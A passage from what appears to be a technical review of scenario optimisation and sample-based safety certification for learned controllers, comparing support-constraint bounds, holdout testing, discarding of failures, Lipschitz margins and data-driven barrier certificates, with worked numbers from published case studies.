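For the program with 100 variables and 15,464 samples, at β = 10⁻⁶, a count of three support constraints gives ε = 0.0016, about six times smaller than the bound of 0.01 available in advance. If all 100 possible support constraints are present, ε(100) is 0.0108, slightly worse than the advance bound.

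Counting the support constraints can be slow, because the direct method removes each sample in turn and solves the program again, N times in all. In a convex program, only constraints that hold with equality at the solution can be support constraints, so only those need testing, and there are often few of them. However, Shang and You (2019) point out in *A Posteriori Probabilistic Bounds of Convex Scenario Programs with Validation Tests* that a constraint can hold with equality without being a support constraint.

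Counting support constraints fails for the four corners of a square. The smallest disk containing them touches all four, but removing any one corner leaves two opposite corners that fix the same disk. No single corner is therefore a support constraint, although together the corners determine the disk. Such cases are called degenerate, and they can arise with positive probability when the data are rounded or take few values. Carè and colleagues instead define complexity as the size of the smallest group of samples that reproduces the solution, which is two for the square. With this count, the upper bound holds whether or not the problem is degenerate.

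The number of support constraints can also give a lower bound on the violation probability if the problem is not degenerate. *On the consistency of the risk evaluation in the scenario approach* (Garatti and Campi, 2021) shows that the resulting interval centres on s/N, the complexity divided by the number of samples. The interval's width shrinks in proportion to 1/N if the complexity is fixed, and at a rate close to 1/√N if the complexity grows with N. Support constraints therefore give much the same information as failures in a holdout test, even though the design satisfies every sample and the engineer has set none aside.

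Earlier bounds for nonconvex problems lacked this property. Garatti and Campi compare their interval with an older formula that also depends only on N, β and the complexity. If a tenth of the samples are support constraints, the true violation probability tends to 0.1 as N grows, but the older bound never falls below about 0.30. How conservative a scenario certificate is for a nonconvex design therefore depends partly on which formula produced it.

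### Nonconvex designs and sample compression

The count does not require convexity because it depends on how the design responds to data. Carè and colleagues list three conditions on the rule that turns samples into a design. The design must not depend on the order of the samples, and when samples are added, it must stay the same if it satisfies all of them and change if it violates any. An exact optimiser that breaks ties consistently meets all three conditions, whether or not the scenario program is convex.

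*Bridging conformal prediction and scenario optimization* (O'Sullivan, Romao and Margellos, 2025) describes the set of support constraints as a compression of the sample, because solving the program with those samples alone gives the same answer. A design that can be rebuilt from 20 of 3,000 samples cannot have been fitted closely to the other 2,980, so they behave almost like a test set. The bound is looser than it would be for a real test set because it has to account for the number of ways the 20 could have been chosen.

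Standard network training breaks the second condition. Every training sample changes the weights a little, even if the network already handles it well, so the result depends on all N samples and can't be reproduced from a smaller subset. Pick-to-Learn restores the condition by wrapping a selection procedure around an existing training algorithm. It starts from a fixed initial network and an empty training list. It then repeatedly adds the sample that the network handles worst to the list and retrains on the list alone, stopping when the network meets the requirement on every sample outside the list. The final network depends only on the list, so the length of the list replaces s in the formula. If 100 of 15,464 samples end up on the list, ε is 0.0108, regardless of how many weights the network has.

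Building the list for a learned controller takes a lot of computation. Each addition changes the controller, so each check requires new rollouts from all the remaining starting states. A list of 100 samples out of 15,464 would take about 1.5 million rollouts and 100 rounds of training. If the simulator that runs the rollouts can also generate new starting states with no extra effort, a holdout test reaches the same ε with about a thousandth as many rollouts. Building the list makes more sense when scenarios are scarce and rollouts take little compute, for instance if each scenario is a gust of wind that somebody had to record in flight.

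### Certifying a property that the design ignored

Engineers often want to check a requirement that they did not impose when they computed the design. They may have designed a controller to stabilise an aircraft and later want the probability that it does so with a good margin. Or the true requirement may have been too hard to optimise, so they designed for a simpler substitute. *Post-Design Verification in the Scenario Approach* (Garatti, 2025) and the longer 2026 paper by Carè and colleagues show how to bound the probability of violating such a requirement using the same samples that produced the design.

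Carè and colleagues count how many of the samples used for the design fail the new, stricter requirement, add this number to the complexity of the design, and put the total into ε(·). These samples can't serve as a holdout test because the design has already adapted to them. With 2,000 samples, β = 10⁻⁶ and a design with five support constraints, the bound for the original requirement is about 0.015. If 12 samples fail the stricter requirement, the total is at most 17, and the bound for that requirement is about 0.025.

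The proof treats the design and the number of samples that fail the new requirement as a single, larger decision. This decision changes when a new sample fails the new requirement, because the number goes up, but stays the same when the sample meets both the original requirement and the new one. The larger decision therefore satisfies the three conditions even when the design alone does not satisfy them for the new requirement, so the existing theorem applies.

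### Holdout against wait-and-judge in experiments

In a 2025 paper, Dietrich and colleagues compared the two ways of using a fixed number of samples. They had 3,000 simulated end states of a system and wanted a small set that would contain a new end state with high probability. They built the set from two or three bell-shaped functions, depending on the system, and made these as narrow as they could while keeping the design samples inside the set. This is a nonconvex scenario program. For wait-and-judge, they used all 3,000 samples for the design and then counted support constraints. For the holdout method, they designed the set with some of the samples and tested it on the rest, using nine different splits. The confidence parameter was 10⁻⁹ throughout.

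The two systems were the Duffing oscillator, which has two state variables and is a standard example of chaotic motion, and a quadrotor model with six state variables.

| System | Method | Design samples | Test samples | ε | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Duffing oscillator | Wait-and-judge | 3,000 | none | 0.035 | 22 minutes |
| Duffing oscillator | Holdout, even split (also the best) | 1,500 | 1,500 | 0.018 | 10–15 seconds |
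| Quadrotor | Wait-and-judge | 3,000 | none | 0.051 | 5.5 hours |
| Quadrotor | Holdout, even split | 1,500 | 1,500 | 0.026 | 35–50 seconds |
| Quadrotor | Holdout, best split | 1,000 | 2,000 | 0.019 | 35–50 seconds |

The holdout bounds are about half the wait-and-judge bounds or smaller, and the computation is dozens to hundreds of times faster because wait-and-judge had to solve the program again after removing each sample. For the splits in the table, the measure of set size that Dietrich and colleagues report is within about 2% of the wait-and-judge value, so larger sets do not explain the lower bounds. About a thousand samples were evidently enough to find a good set, and the other two thousand were more useful for testing it.

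Very uneven splits did badly, whether they left too few samples for the test or too few for the design. With ten design samples, the oscillator's set was about a third of the usual size and missed so many of the 2,990 test samples that ε was 0.776.

Choosing the best of nine splits after seeing the results requires the same kind of correction as choosing the best of several controllers. The effect is small, since dividing β by nine raises the best bounds to roughly 0.019 and 0.020, and an even split chosen beforehand would have beaten wait-and-judge on both systems anyway. More serious limitations are that neither system has a learned controller and that two low-dimensional examples with one family of sets are a narrow basis for a general ranking.

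In another example, Dietrich and colleagues bounded whole trajectories of a simple linear system instead of end states. They did not try wait-and-judge, because it would have required refitting the entire tube after removing each trajectory. The holdout test took about five minutes and found that 138 of 1,500 test trajectories left the tube at some point, which gave an upper bound of 0.144 on the probability of leaving it. The result is poor, but the engineer learns from it that the design needs work.

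### When reusing the data still pays

Holdout testing is clearly better when fresh samples are easy to obtain and the design has many parameters. With few samples and few decision variables, using every sample for the design can give a tighter bound. For a fully supported convex program with three decision variables, 500 samples in all and β = 10⁻⁶, this gives ε = 0.038. Holding out half the samples for testing gives 0.054 at best, when no test sample fails. That outcome is unlikely, because a design based on 250 samples has an average violation probability of 3/251, so about three test samples fail on average. Three failures give a bound of 0.082, more than twice the scenario bound, for a design based on half as much data.

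Shang and You derive bounds for convex programs that use both the number of support constraints and the number of failures in a separate validation set, so engineers who have some test data don't have to choose between the two. These bounds are never higher than the wait-and-judge bounds, which use the support constraints alone. In their case study, which designs a controller for an aircraft's lateral motion, the support constraints supply most of the information until the validation set grows large enough for its results to supply more. This approach suits a system already in service, where new data keep arriving after the design is complete.

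None of the conditions that favour reusing design data for verification hold for a neural controller in a fast simulator. The controller has hundreds of thousands of parameters, the problem is not convex in them, counting support constraints would require repeated training, and another thousand rollouts may take only minutes. Scenario programs are more useful for small decisions around such a controller, such as choosing the last layer of a certificate or the threshold on a learned value function that marks the edge of the safe set. A threshold is a single decision variable (d = 1), so the scenario bound needs no more samples than a clean holdout test.

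## Why allowing no failures shrinks the certified safe set

The claimed safe set contains every state whose predicted clearance, the learned value Ṽ(x, 0), is above a threshold δ. With an exact network, δ = 0 would be correct. Real networks predict positive clearance for some states that lead to a collision, so the engineer has to raise δ until the set excludes enough of them. If the certificate allows no sampled failures, the threshold can be far higher than the failure target requires, and the vehicle then has to avoid many states it could handle.

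### Raising the threshold until nothing fails

In their 2022 paper, Lin and Bansal find the threshold by repeated sampling. They first draw N starting states from the whole state space and roll each one out under the learned controller. They set the threshold to the highest learned value among the starts that fail. They then draw N fresh states with learned values above the threshold and repeat, stopping when a batch contains no failures.

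This is a scenario program with one decision variable, δ. Its solution is the smallest δ that is at least Ṽ at every sampled failure, and the safe rollouts impose no constraint. The only support constraint therefore comes from the failing state with the highest Ṽ.

The certificate is based on the final batch, which is newly sampled and contains no failures. For ε = 0.001 and β = 10⁻¹⁶, Lin and Bansal use 75,683 rollouts per batch, from the simplified formula N ≥ 2(ln(1/β) + 1)/ε. The exact zero-failure rule needs 36,823, about half as many. Each new batch gives a set that violates the ε bound another chance to pass by luck, but ten batches raise the probability of a false certificate to at most 10⁻¹⁵, which is still negligible.

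The resulting thresholds vary widely. For a single car avoiding a circular obstacle, a well-trained network gave δ = −0.0016, so the network had been slightly too cautious and verification removed none of its safe set. A deliberately under-trained network for the same problem gave δ = 0.3728, which means at least one start with a predicted clearance of about 0.37 metres had ended in a collision with an obstacle only 0.25 metres in radius. For the three cars, verification removed 26% of the learned safe set.

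The under-trained network made most of its unsafe errors near one heading, θ = π. Because the same threshold applies at every heading, the safe set also shrank where the network was almost right. This is why correcting ten groups of states separately, as described earlier, enlarged the set by 35%.

### How the worst sampled error sets the threshold

An invented example shows how the no-failure threshold depends on the number of samples. Suppose that a state drawn from some fixed region is unsafe and has a learned value above δ with probability

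q(δ) = 0.001 · exp(−10δ), for δ ≥ 0.

At δ = 0, a fraction q = 10⁻³ of states are unsafe although the network classifies them as safe. Unsafe states become rarer as the learned value rises, but they never disappear. Reducing q to 10⁻⁴ requires exp(−10δ) = 0.1, or δ ≈ 0.23.

The engineer doesn't know q and has only samples. Among N samples, the expected number of unsafe states above δ is N · q(δ). The highest unsafe state typically lies near the δ where this number equals 1, which is δ = ln(0.001N)/10. The no-failure threshold is therefore about 0.23 with 10,000 samples and about 0.69 with a million. Every tenfold increase in the number of samples raises the threshold by another 0.23, even though the controller and the network haven't changed.

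The table also shows how much volume the threshold removes from the certified safe set if the learned values are spread evenly between 0 and 1. The failure rates are for states drawn from the whole region, and β is 10⁻⁶.

| Samples | Failures allowed | Typical δ | Share of region certified | True failure rate | Certified ε |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 0 | 0.23 | 77% | 1.0 × 10⁻⁴ | 1.4 × 10⁻³ |
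| 138,149 | 0 | 0.49 | 51% | 7.2 × 10⁻⁶ | 1.0 × 10⁻⁴ |
| 1,000,000 | 0 | 0.69 | 31% | 1.0 × 10⁻⁶ | 1.4 × 10⁻⁵ |
| 1,000,000 | 55 | 0.29 | 71% | 5.6 × 10⁻⁵ | 1.0 × 10⁻⁴ |
| 10,000,000 | 852 | 0.25 | 75% | 8.5 × 10⁻⁵ | 1.0 × 10⁻⁴ |

With 10,000 samples, the threshold happens to be right, but the engineer can't prove it, because 10,000 rollouts without a failure certify only that the failure probability is at most 0.0014. The smallest failure-free sample that can certify 10⁻⁴ moves the threshold to about 0.49, which excludes a third of the volume that would have met the target. With a million samples, the set shrinks to 31% of the region, and its failure probability is about a hundredth of the target.

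If some failures are allowed, the certified set grows with more simulation instead of shrinking, and approaches the 77% that a perfectly informed engineer would certify. A million samples at a true failure rate of 10⁻⁴ would contain 100 failures on average, and the chance of 55 or fewer is below 10⁻⁶. The engineer can therefore discard the 55 failing states with the highest learned values and set the threshold at the 56th, which is typically near 0.29.

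Discarding the highest values also makes the result more repeatable. Over repeated draws of a million samples, the no-failure threshold has a standard deviation of about 0.13, because it depends on a single extreme state. The 56th-highest value varies a tenth as much.

The same arithmetic explains much of the gap between the bound and the true failure rate in Lin and Bansal's 2022 experiments. A no-failure threshold typically leaves a failure rate of about 1/N or less, while their formula certifies about 76/N, so the bound should be at least 76 times the true rate for any system. They tested each case on a million new states and measured true rates of 3 in a million for the under-trained car, 5 in a million for the three cars and 5 in a million for a six-dimensional rocket landing. These rates are all below 1/75,683, or 13 in a million, but the rate for the well-trained single car was higher,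 at 32 in a million.

Lin and Bansal report that the procedure usually stops after three or four batches, and they suggest that it stops sooner when the network is better. But quick stopping is weak evidence of a good network. If all batches came from the same region and each contained errors, the chance that each of the first n batches produced a worse failure than all earlier batches would be 1/n!, regardless of the network's quality. The procedure would then stop after e, or about 2.7, batches on average. Sampling only above the current threshold makes further failures more likely and raises this average somewhat.

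### The extra factor for discarding

Discarding a sampled constraint weakens the guarantee, and the loss depends on how much freedom the engineer has in choosing which constraints to discard. Campi and Garatti (2010), in *A Sampling-and-Discarding Approach to Chance-Constrained Optimization*, give the general bound. If a convex scenario program has d decision variables and the engineer discards k of N constraints, the violation probability is at most ε, with probability at least 1 − β, whenever

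C(k+d−1, k) · Σᵢ₌₀ᵏ⁺ᵈ⁻¹ C(N, i) εⁱ (1 − ε)ᴺ⁻ⁱ ≤ β.

The engineer may use any procedure to pick the k constraints, as long as the final solution violates all of them. The sum is the usual binomial tail with k + d − 1 in place of d − 1, but the factor in front is new.

Finding the shortest interval that contains all but k of N random numbers shows where the binomial coefficient in the bound comes from. This problem has two decision variables, the endpoints. The k discarded numbers can be split between the bottom and the top in k + 1 ways. For any split fixed in advance, the binomial sum is the exact probability that the interval misses more than ε of the distribution. But an engineer who compares all k + 1 intervals and keeps the shortest may pick one that is short because the sample was misleading. Adding up the k + 1 equal probabilities accounts for this, and multiplies the binomial sum by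 k + 1, which is C(k+1, k).

The general proof adds up probabilities over every group of k samples that the engineer might discard. For a given group, the other N − k samples must produce a solution whose violation probability v exceeds ε, and all k discarded samples must violate it, which has probability vᵏ. In a fully supported problem, v has the distribution from the earlier proof for N − k samples, so the total is

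C(N, k) ∫ vᵏ · d · C(N−k, d) vᵈ⁻¹ (1 − v)ᴺ⁻ᵏ⁻ᵈ dv, with v running from ε to 1.

This equals the binomial sum multiplied by C(k+d−1, k).

With one decision variable, the bound needs no correction for the choice of which samples fail. If a threshold has exactly k failing samples above it, they must be the k highest, so the sum counts nothing twice and the factor is C(k, k) = 1. A safe-set threshold can therefore use the binomial tail unchanged, which gives the 55 in the example.

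For larger d, the factor grows quickly but has a limited effect on the required sample size N, because N depends on β only through its logarithm. With ten variables and 50 discarded constraints, the factor is about 12.6 billion. At ε = 0.01 and β = 10⁻⁶, it raises N from about 10,400 to about 14,700.

Romao, Papachristodoulou and Margellos (2020), in *On the exact feasibility of convex scenario programs with discarded constraints*, remove the factor by fixing the rule for which samples to discard, instead of letting the engineer choose. They solve the program with all the samples, discard the d support constraints, and repeat with the remaining samples until k are gone. For the interval, this means dropping the smallest and the largest number at each stage. The samples then determine a single candidate solution. The k discarded samples and the d that support the final solution are enough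 to reproduce the sequence, so these k + d samples are a compression of the data, and the binomial sum holds without the factor.

The method requires the program to be convex and non-degenerate, and k to be a multiple of d. If a stage has fewer than d support constraints, the procedure fills the batch with other samples in an order fixed beforehand, and discarding those may not improve the solution. However, the final solution no longer has to violate every discarded constraint.

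Romao and colleagues tested the bound on a production-planning problem with ten variables and 2,000 samples. It allowed more discards than the older bound and improved the objective by about 4% at ε = 0.08. At ε = 0.03 or below, it brought no gain because it allowed too few discards for batches of ten to help. Discarding 100 samples in batches of ten takes 11 optimisations, compared with 1,101 for a greedy method that tries each support constraint in turn.

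### What tolerating failures gained for the three cars

Lin and Bansal apply discarding to the three cars in their 2023 paper. They fix a threshold, draw N states from the set above it, count the k failures and compute ε from the binomial tail. In the proof, they rank the rollouts by cost J and discard the k that fail, which again leaves a program with one variable. (Whether the engineer may choose k after seeing the results is a separate question.)

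At β = 10⁻¹⁶, the earlier no-failure method certified a volume of 0.56 at a safety level of 99.999%. Lowering the safety level to 99.974% with this method raised the volume to 0.81, an increase of 45%. The upper bound on the failure rate rose 26-fold, from 0.001% to 0.026%. Over 10,000 independent runs, these bounds allow an average of at most 0.1 and 2.6 failures, respectively.

An example in the same paper has 731 failures in 3,684,118 rollouts, which gives this level of 99.974%. The observed failure rate is 0.020%, and the upper bound of 0.026% is about a third higher. A test of the same size with no failures would have certified 99.999%, but only for a set small enough to contain no sampled failures. Lin and Bansal also fixed the safety level at 99.968% and increased the number of rollouts. The certified volume grew and then levelled off, presumably because the bound had come close to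 the true failure rate and a larger set would have been less safe than the target.

### Retraining the network on rollout results

Discarding can't help much if the network ranks the states badly. Every threshold on Ṽ keeps the states above it and rejects those below, so if a group of unsafe states has high learned values, the engineer must either accept those failures or give up all the safe states ranked below them. Ranking the states by J, the clearance the controller actually achieves, would be ideal, because a threshold of zero would then separate the safe states from the unsafe ones exactly.

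In the 2023 paper, Lin and Bansal therefore retrain the network to predict J. They sample states xᵢ, roll each one out, and minimise the weighted squared error

(1/n) Σᵢ wᵢ (Ṽ(xᵢ, 0) − J(xᵢ))².

The weight wᵢ is 1 where the network overestimates the clearance and 0.001 where it underestimates it. An overestimate can put a state that leads to a crash inside the safe set, while an underestimate only excludes a safe state. The method keeps the version of the network saved during training that gives the lowest maximum value to any unsafe state in a separate validation sample. The certificate then needs fresh rollouts, because the earlier ones have influenced the ranking.

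They tested retraining on three problems with ε = 10⁻⁴ and β = 10⁻¹⁶, using the method that tolerates failures in every case:

| Problem | Safe volume before retraining | Safe volume after retraining |
|---|---|---|
| Three cars avoiding collisions | 0.782 | 0.8 |
| Rocket landing | 0.334 | 0.366 |
| Rocket landing with no-go zones | 0 | 0.19 |

The gain for the three-car system was only 2.3%. Most of the visible change in the tube is at positions where the third car is between the other two, and Lin and Bansal suspect that the original network had trouble modelling safety there.

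The rocket's certified safe set grew by 9.6%, mostly in one corner of the state space. Trajectories from that corner leave the region the network was trained on, so the learned values there were wrong. But the network still ranked neighbouring states in the right order, and the controller steers using only the slope of Ṽ, so it landed the rocket anyway.

In the third problem, the rocket has to reach the landing zone without dropping below that zone's altitude or entering tall no-go zones to one side of it. No threshold on the original network met ε = 10⁻⁴, so nothing could be certified. Retraining changes the network that ranks the states but not the controller. The controller could therefore already handle the states in the recovered volume of 0.19 at the required failure rate, and the earlier result of zero was due entirely to the ranking.

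### Living with a known failure rate

The drawback of tolerating failures is that the certified set includes some unsafe states. For the three cars, the larger certified set contains states, making up at most 0.026% of its volume, from which the controller crashes every time.

Engineers know the exact starting state of every sampled failure, but 731 points are too few to map this region in nine dimensions. Cutting each axis in half produces 512 cells, which leaves fewer than two failures per cell on average. The failures are more informative if they cluster, as the under-trained car's did near one heading, because the engineer can then exclude that heading or train the network further around it. Removing only the failing points achieves nothing because they have no volume, so the engineer has to guess how large a neighbourhood to remove around each one, and the trimmed set then needs a fresh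 test.

A safe set certified with no failures can still contain unsafe starting states. Lin and Bansal's 2022 safe set for the three cars passed its certifying test without a failure, but a million later rollouts found five. The set has fewer unsafe starting states than one certified with some failures allowed, but the certifying test located none of them.

A smaller certified set is safer in operation if the vehicle can stay inside it, for instance because a dispatcher chooses the starting states. But if the vehicle often has to leave the set, safety depends on what it does outside, where the certificate gives no guarantee. A set of volume 0.56 with a very low failure rate could then lead to more accidents than one of volume 0.81 with a moderate failure rate. Neither of Lin and Bansal's papers tests this, because their rollouts all start inside the set.

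### Verifying locally as well as globally

Another way to limit the effect of a few bad states is to split the state space into cells and verify each one separately, so that an error in one cell doesn't raise the threshold in the others. Each cell then needs its own full sample. With 512 cells and 75,683 rollouts per cell, a single round takes about 39 million rollouts. Dividing each of the nine axes into ten would produce a billion cells.

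Certifying each cell separately enlarges the safe set and also limits the failure rate in every cell to 0.001. A global bound of ε = 0.001 would still allow a controller to crash from half of the starts in one of 512 equal cells.

Smith and colleagues avoid most of this shrinkage by verifying only the states near the vehicle's current state. Their drone has to overtake an opponent and pass through a gate first, while avoiding the downward airflow beneath the other drone. The two drones' joint state has 12 dimensions. Before the race, they compute a coarse global certificate from 158 pairs of nearby starting states. They apply the same actions from both states in each pair, record how far apart the trajectories drift, and subtract an allowance for the largest drift from every predicted clearance. The states that remain safe after this subtraction form the global safe set.

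If the drone leaves this set during the race, the software finds the nearest point on the set's boundary and places a ball around it. It simulates the learned controller from 158 random starts in the ball. If any of them fails, it shrinks the ball to exclude the failure nearest the centre and samples again. It certifies the ball once a batch has no failures. The learned controller stays in control while the drone is inside the global set or the ball. Elsewhere, a planner that simulates many possible action sequences takes over and steers the drone towards the nearest certified states, without a guarantee.

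In 500 simulated starts, the combined system safely reached the gate ahead of the opponent more often than the learned controller alone, the planner alone or several controllers with other safety mechanisms. No comparison removes only local verification, so its contribution is uncertain, but the timing data suggest it was modest. In 50 races, the software tried local verification at 47% of control steps and still called the fallback planner at 38%, so local verification apparently kept the learned controller in use at only about 9% of steps.

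The guarantees are also much weaker than Lin and Bansal's. Smith and colleagues use ε = 0.1 and β = 0.001, the smallest values that kept the number of simulations manageable during flight. With this ε, the controller may fail from up to a tenth of the states in a certified ball. Certifying a ball at ε = 10⁻⁴ and β = 10⁻⁶ would take 138,149 rollouts. The drone chooses a new action every 0.1 seconds, but even with 158 rollouts the computation took 0.126 seconds per step on average.

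Another weakness of the global certificate is that its proof bounds the drift at each time step separately, but the certificate is valid only if the bounds hold at every step until the drone reaches its target. Treating the 30 steps as 30 decision variables would fix this, but the smallest ε that 158 samples could support would then be about 0.3.

The local certificates are stronger than their stated parameters suggest. Smith and colleagues leave a guarantee for the whole process of shrinking and retesting to future work, but adding up the probabilities of error across tests gives a rough bound. If the failure rate is above 0.1, the chance that all 158 rollouts are clean is at most 0.9¹⁵⁸, or 6 in 100 million. A false certificate would be very unlikely even over the roughly 670 steps at which the software tried local verification, with several batches at each step.

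Some of this slack could be used to tolerate failures. With 158 rollouts from a fixed ball, the binomial tail allows up to four failures at ε = 0.1 and β = 0.001. The software could then keep a ball with up to four failing starts instead of shrinking it after the first one, but the drone might be flying through the part of the ball where the controller fails.

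## From most states to every state

More rollouts make ε smaller but never bring it to zero, so a small region of starting states from which the controller always crashes can remain. To rule out such a region, the engineer has to assume something about the unsampled states. The usual assumption is a Lipschitz constant, a number L such that the clearance J changes by at most L for each unit of distance between two starting states.

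### How a Lipschitz constant covers the gaps

Suppose that at some state the clearance falls short of a required level by γ. It then falls short, by smaller amounts, at every state within a distance γ/L, so a deep shortfall cannot be narrow. If the state space is a ball of radius 1 in n dimensions, the states with a shortfall fill at least a fraction (γ/L)ⁿ of it. A certificate that limits this fraction to ε therefore also limits the depth of the shortfall:

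(γ/L)ⁿ ≤ ε, or equivalently γ ≤ L · ε^(1/n).

The engineer can exploit this by requiring more clearance than necessary. If at most a fraction ε of the states have a clearance below L · ε^(1/n), then no state has a clearance below zero. The margin turns a statement about most states into one about every state, and only the confidence parameter β remains. (Near the edge of the state space the margin has to be larger, because part of the ball around a bad state lies outside. At a corner of an n-dimensional box, only one part in 2ⁿ lies inside.)

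In their 2025 paper, Dietrich and colleagues prove that a smaller margin is not enough. Their example is a cone, with a shortfall at state x of

h(x) = δ − L‖x‖.

This function has Lipschitz constant L and is positive only within δ/L of the centre, a region that occupies a fraction (δ/L)ⁿ of the unit ball. Choosing δ = L · ε^(1/n) makes that fraction exactly ε. The function then satisfies everything the engineer knows, yet it reaches L · ε^(1/n) at the centre.

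Since N clean samples give an ε of roughly 1/N, a margin of γ takes on the order of (L/γ)ⁿ samples. For L/γ = 10, the numbers are:

| Dimensions n | (L/γ)ⁿ | Clean rollouts needed at β = 10⁻⁶ |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 100 | 1,375 |
| 6 | 1 million | 13.8 million |
| 9 | 1 billion | 13.8 billion |

The last column comes from the zero-failure rule with ε = 10⁻ⁿ. A fast simulator might run even the number of rollouts in the bottom row, but a ratio of 10 is generous. In nine dimensions, halving the margin multiplies the number of rollouts by 512. With the 138,149 rollouts that certify ε = 0.0001, the margin is 0.01L in two dimensions, 0.22L in six and 0.36L in nine. The margin in nine dimensions is more than a third of the largest possible change in clearance between the ball's centre and its edge.

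For whole rollouts, L can be very large. If the gap between two neighbouring trajectories can widen at a rate per second equal to its current size, it can grow by a factor of e⁵, or about 148, in five seconds. With L = 148 and γ = 0.1, the nine-dimensional count exceeds 10²⁸. A controller that pulls neighbouring trajectories together has a much smaller L, but some learned controllers have no finite L. The three-car controller, for example, always steers hard left or hard right, and if the network puts the switch between them in the wrong place, one of two almost identical starts can lead to a safe pass and the other to a collision.

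### Whether the assumption makes random sampling unnecessary

Dietrich and colleagues argue that an engineer who knows L has little reason to sample at random. The engineer could instead spread the starting states evenly, roll each one out, and subtract L times the largest distance from any state to its nearest test point. This procedure, called "sample and cover", uses neither ε nor β. In two dimensions with L/γ = 10, somewhat more than 100 evenly spaced runs prove safety outright, whereas random sampling takes 1,375 runs and leaves a small chance of error.

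Neither approach is practical in high dimensions. By a known result in optimisation theory, any algorithm that only evaluates a function with Lipschitz constant L needs on the order of (L/γ)ⁿ evaluations to find its maximum to within γ. Removing one layer of probability therefore takes about as many evaluations as removing both. Dietrich and colleagues conclude that the extra evaluations are rarely worthwhile where a sampled guarantee is acceptable.

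However, the lower bound is a worst case over all functions with the same L, and many systems have additional structure. In the three-car problem, moving or rotating all the cars together doesn't affect whether they collide, so six numbers describe the situation instead of nine, and at L/γ = 10 the count drops from a billion to a million. This reduction requires a controller that has the same symmetry, for instance because its only inputs are relative positions and headings.

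Local constants can help just as much. Suppose that J is steep in only a thousandth of the volume and four times flatter everywhere else. The flat part then needs 4⁹, or about 262,000, times fewer points per unit of volume, and the total again falls from a billion to about a million. But the engineer has to know where the steep part is, and local slopes estimated from samples can miss it because a steep cone can fit between the samples.

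Some kinds of structure avoid the exponential growth. In their survey, Samari and colleagues class guarantees based on structure separately from statistical and Lipschitz-based ones, and give monotonicity as one example. In a monotone system, raising any coordinate of the starting state never lowers any later coordinate. Two runs, from the lowest and highest corners of a box of starting states, therefore bound every run that starts in the box, in any number of dimensions. A set of heated rooms is monotone, but steering usually is not.

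Wooding, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *k-Inductive Neural Barrier Certificates for Unknown Nonlinear Dynamics*, assume a different kind of structure, in which the next state is an unknown matrix times a known list of terms, such as x₁, e^(−x₁) and sin²(x₁). For a two-dimensional system with six candidate terms, one trajectory of length seven was enough to recover the dynamics. They trained a small neural barrier certificate and used a solver to search the whole state space for a violation. The solver found one, so they retrained the network with extra points near it, and the next search found none.

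That certificate holds at every state and needed far fewer samples than the (L/γ)ⁿ required with a Lipschitz constant alone. However, the data were free of noise, the list has to contain every term in the true dynamics, and Wooding and colleagues acknowledge that this kind of solver scales badly. The result also fits the other half of Dietrich and colleagues' argument, since the same knowledge removed both ε and β.

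### Barrier certificates from sampled states

Barrier certificates avoid the growth of L over a long run because each condition concerns a single step. In *Data-driven verification and synthesis of stochastic systems via barrier certificates*, Salamati, Lavaei and colleagues (2021) apply this idea to systems with unknown dynamics and random noise, extending work by Nejati and others on deterministic systems. They look for a nonnegative polynomial B that is at most 1 on the starting set, at least λ on the unsafe set, and rises by at most c per step on average. After H steps its expected value is at most 1 + cH, so the probability of reaching the unsafe set within H steps is at most (1 + cH)/λ.

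All the conditions are linear in the coefficients of B and in λ and c. Salamati and colleagues impose them at N random states and minimise K, the largest amount by which any condition fails. A negative K means that every sampled condition holds with room to spare. From N, β and the number of decision variables, the scenario theorem gives ε. They then find a radius r such that every ball of radius r centred in the state space has probability at least ε. If

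K + L · r ≤ 0,

the conditions hold at every state, with the stated confidence. Here L is the Lipschitz constant of the conditions, and for uniform sampling r is proportional to ε^(1/n), as in the lower bound.

One of their case studies is a lane-keeping system with three state variables, based on a model of a BMW 320i. They sampled 6 million states, and their procedure requires 3,000 noise samples at each, or 18 billion transitions. The slack was 0.452 and the required margin 0.44, so the test only just succeeded. It certified, with 90% confidence, that the car stays out of the unsafe region for 0.3 seconds with probability at least 80%. At 5 metres per second, the car travels 1.5 metres in that time. The unsafe region is at least 5.5 metres from every starting position and the noise is about a centimetre per step, so the true probability is practically 100%.

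This conservatism comes from the certificate as well as the sampling. In another case study, on the temperature of three rooms, the method also used 6 million states and certified an 80% probability of staying safe. With a known model, the same kind of certificate gave 87.5%. The rooms start at 17 to 18°C, the outside air is at 10°C, and the unsafe region begins at 29°C, so the rooms will almost certainly not reach it in the 15 minutes considered. Most of the gap between 80% and the true probability therefore comes from the certificate rather than the sampling. The number of samples depends largely on dimension. With the same slack and Lipschitz constant, six rooms would take nearly two trillion states, even if the polynomial needed no extra coefficients.

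Their third case study, in which they design a controller for one heated room, shows how the margin shrinks as N grows. The samples cover two dimensions, temperature and heater input, and the target is a safety probability of 80% over five hours:

| Sampled pairs | Margin required | Slack available | Certified |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 9.5 | 0.48 | no |
| 10,000 | 3.0 | 0.42 | no |
| 100,000 | 0.95 | 0.43 | no |
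| 1.5 million | 0.25 | 0.41 | yes |
| 3 million | 0.17 | 0.35 | yes |

For a target safety probability of 90%, verification fails even with 3 million samples. K is then 2.09, so no polynomial of the chosen form meets the conditions even at the sampled points. More samples can't fix this because they only add constraints, although Salamati and colleagues say that a higher safety probability needs more samples. A different form of polynomial or a smaller allowance for noise might help.

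They also simulated 10,000 trajectories of the finished controller, and all were safe. If the starting temperatures were drawn at random, the zero-failure rule gives a failure bound of 0.03% at the same 95% confidence, compared with the certificate's 20%. The certificate covers each starting temperature, while the rollout bound is an average over them, but that advantage hardly seems enough to make anyone prefer the 20% bound.

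The claim to cover every state also depends on L. For a quadratic certificate xᵀPx, L depends on the matrix P, which the program has yet to find. *Data-driven Safety Verification of Stochastic Systems via Barrier Certificates* (2021) bounds L using the largest eigenvalue of P. Salamati and colleagues cap the size of P and raise the cap until the program succeeds. But in their case studies they estimate L by fitting a distribution to the steepest slopes among sampled pairs of states. If the estimate is too low, the guarantee can fail, and the confidence parameters do not account for that error.

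Another weak point is how they handle noise. At each sampled state, they replace the expected next value of B with an average over noise samples and use Chebyshev's inequality to limit the error. In the three-room study, the chance of a large error at any one state is at most 0.005, but across 6 million states that allows 30,000 large errors on average. The program also uses the noise samples to choose B, while the inequality applies to a B fixed beforehand. In *PAC One-Step Safety Certification for Black-Box Discrete-Time Stochastic Systems*, Wu, Wagner and colleagues (2025) raise this objection to several papers that use the inequality this way, and say the step needs further justification.

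### How a long run finds the small bad region

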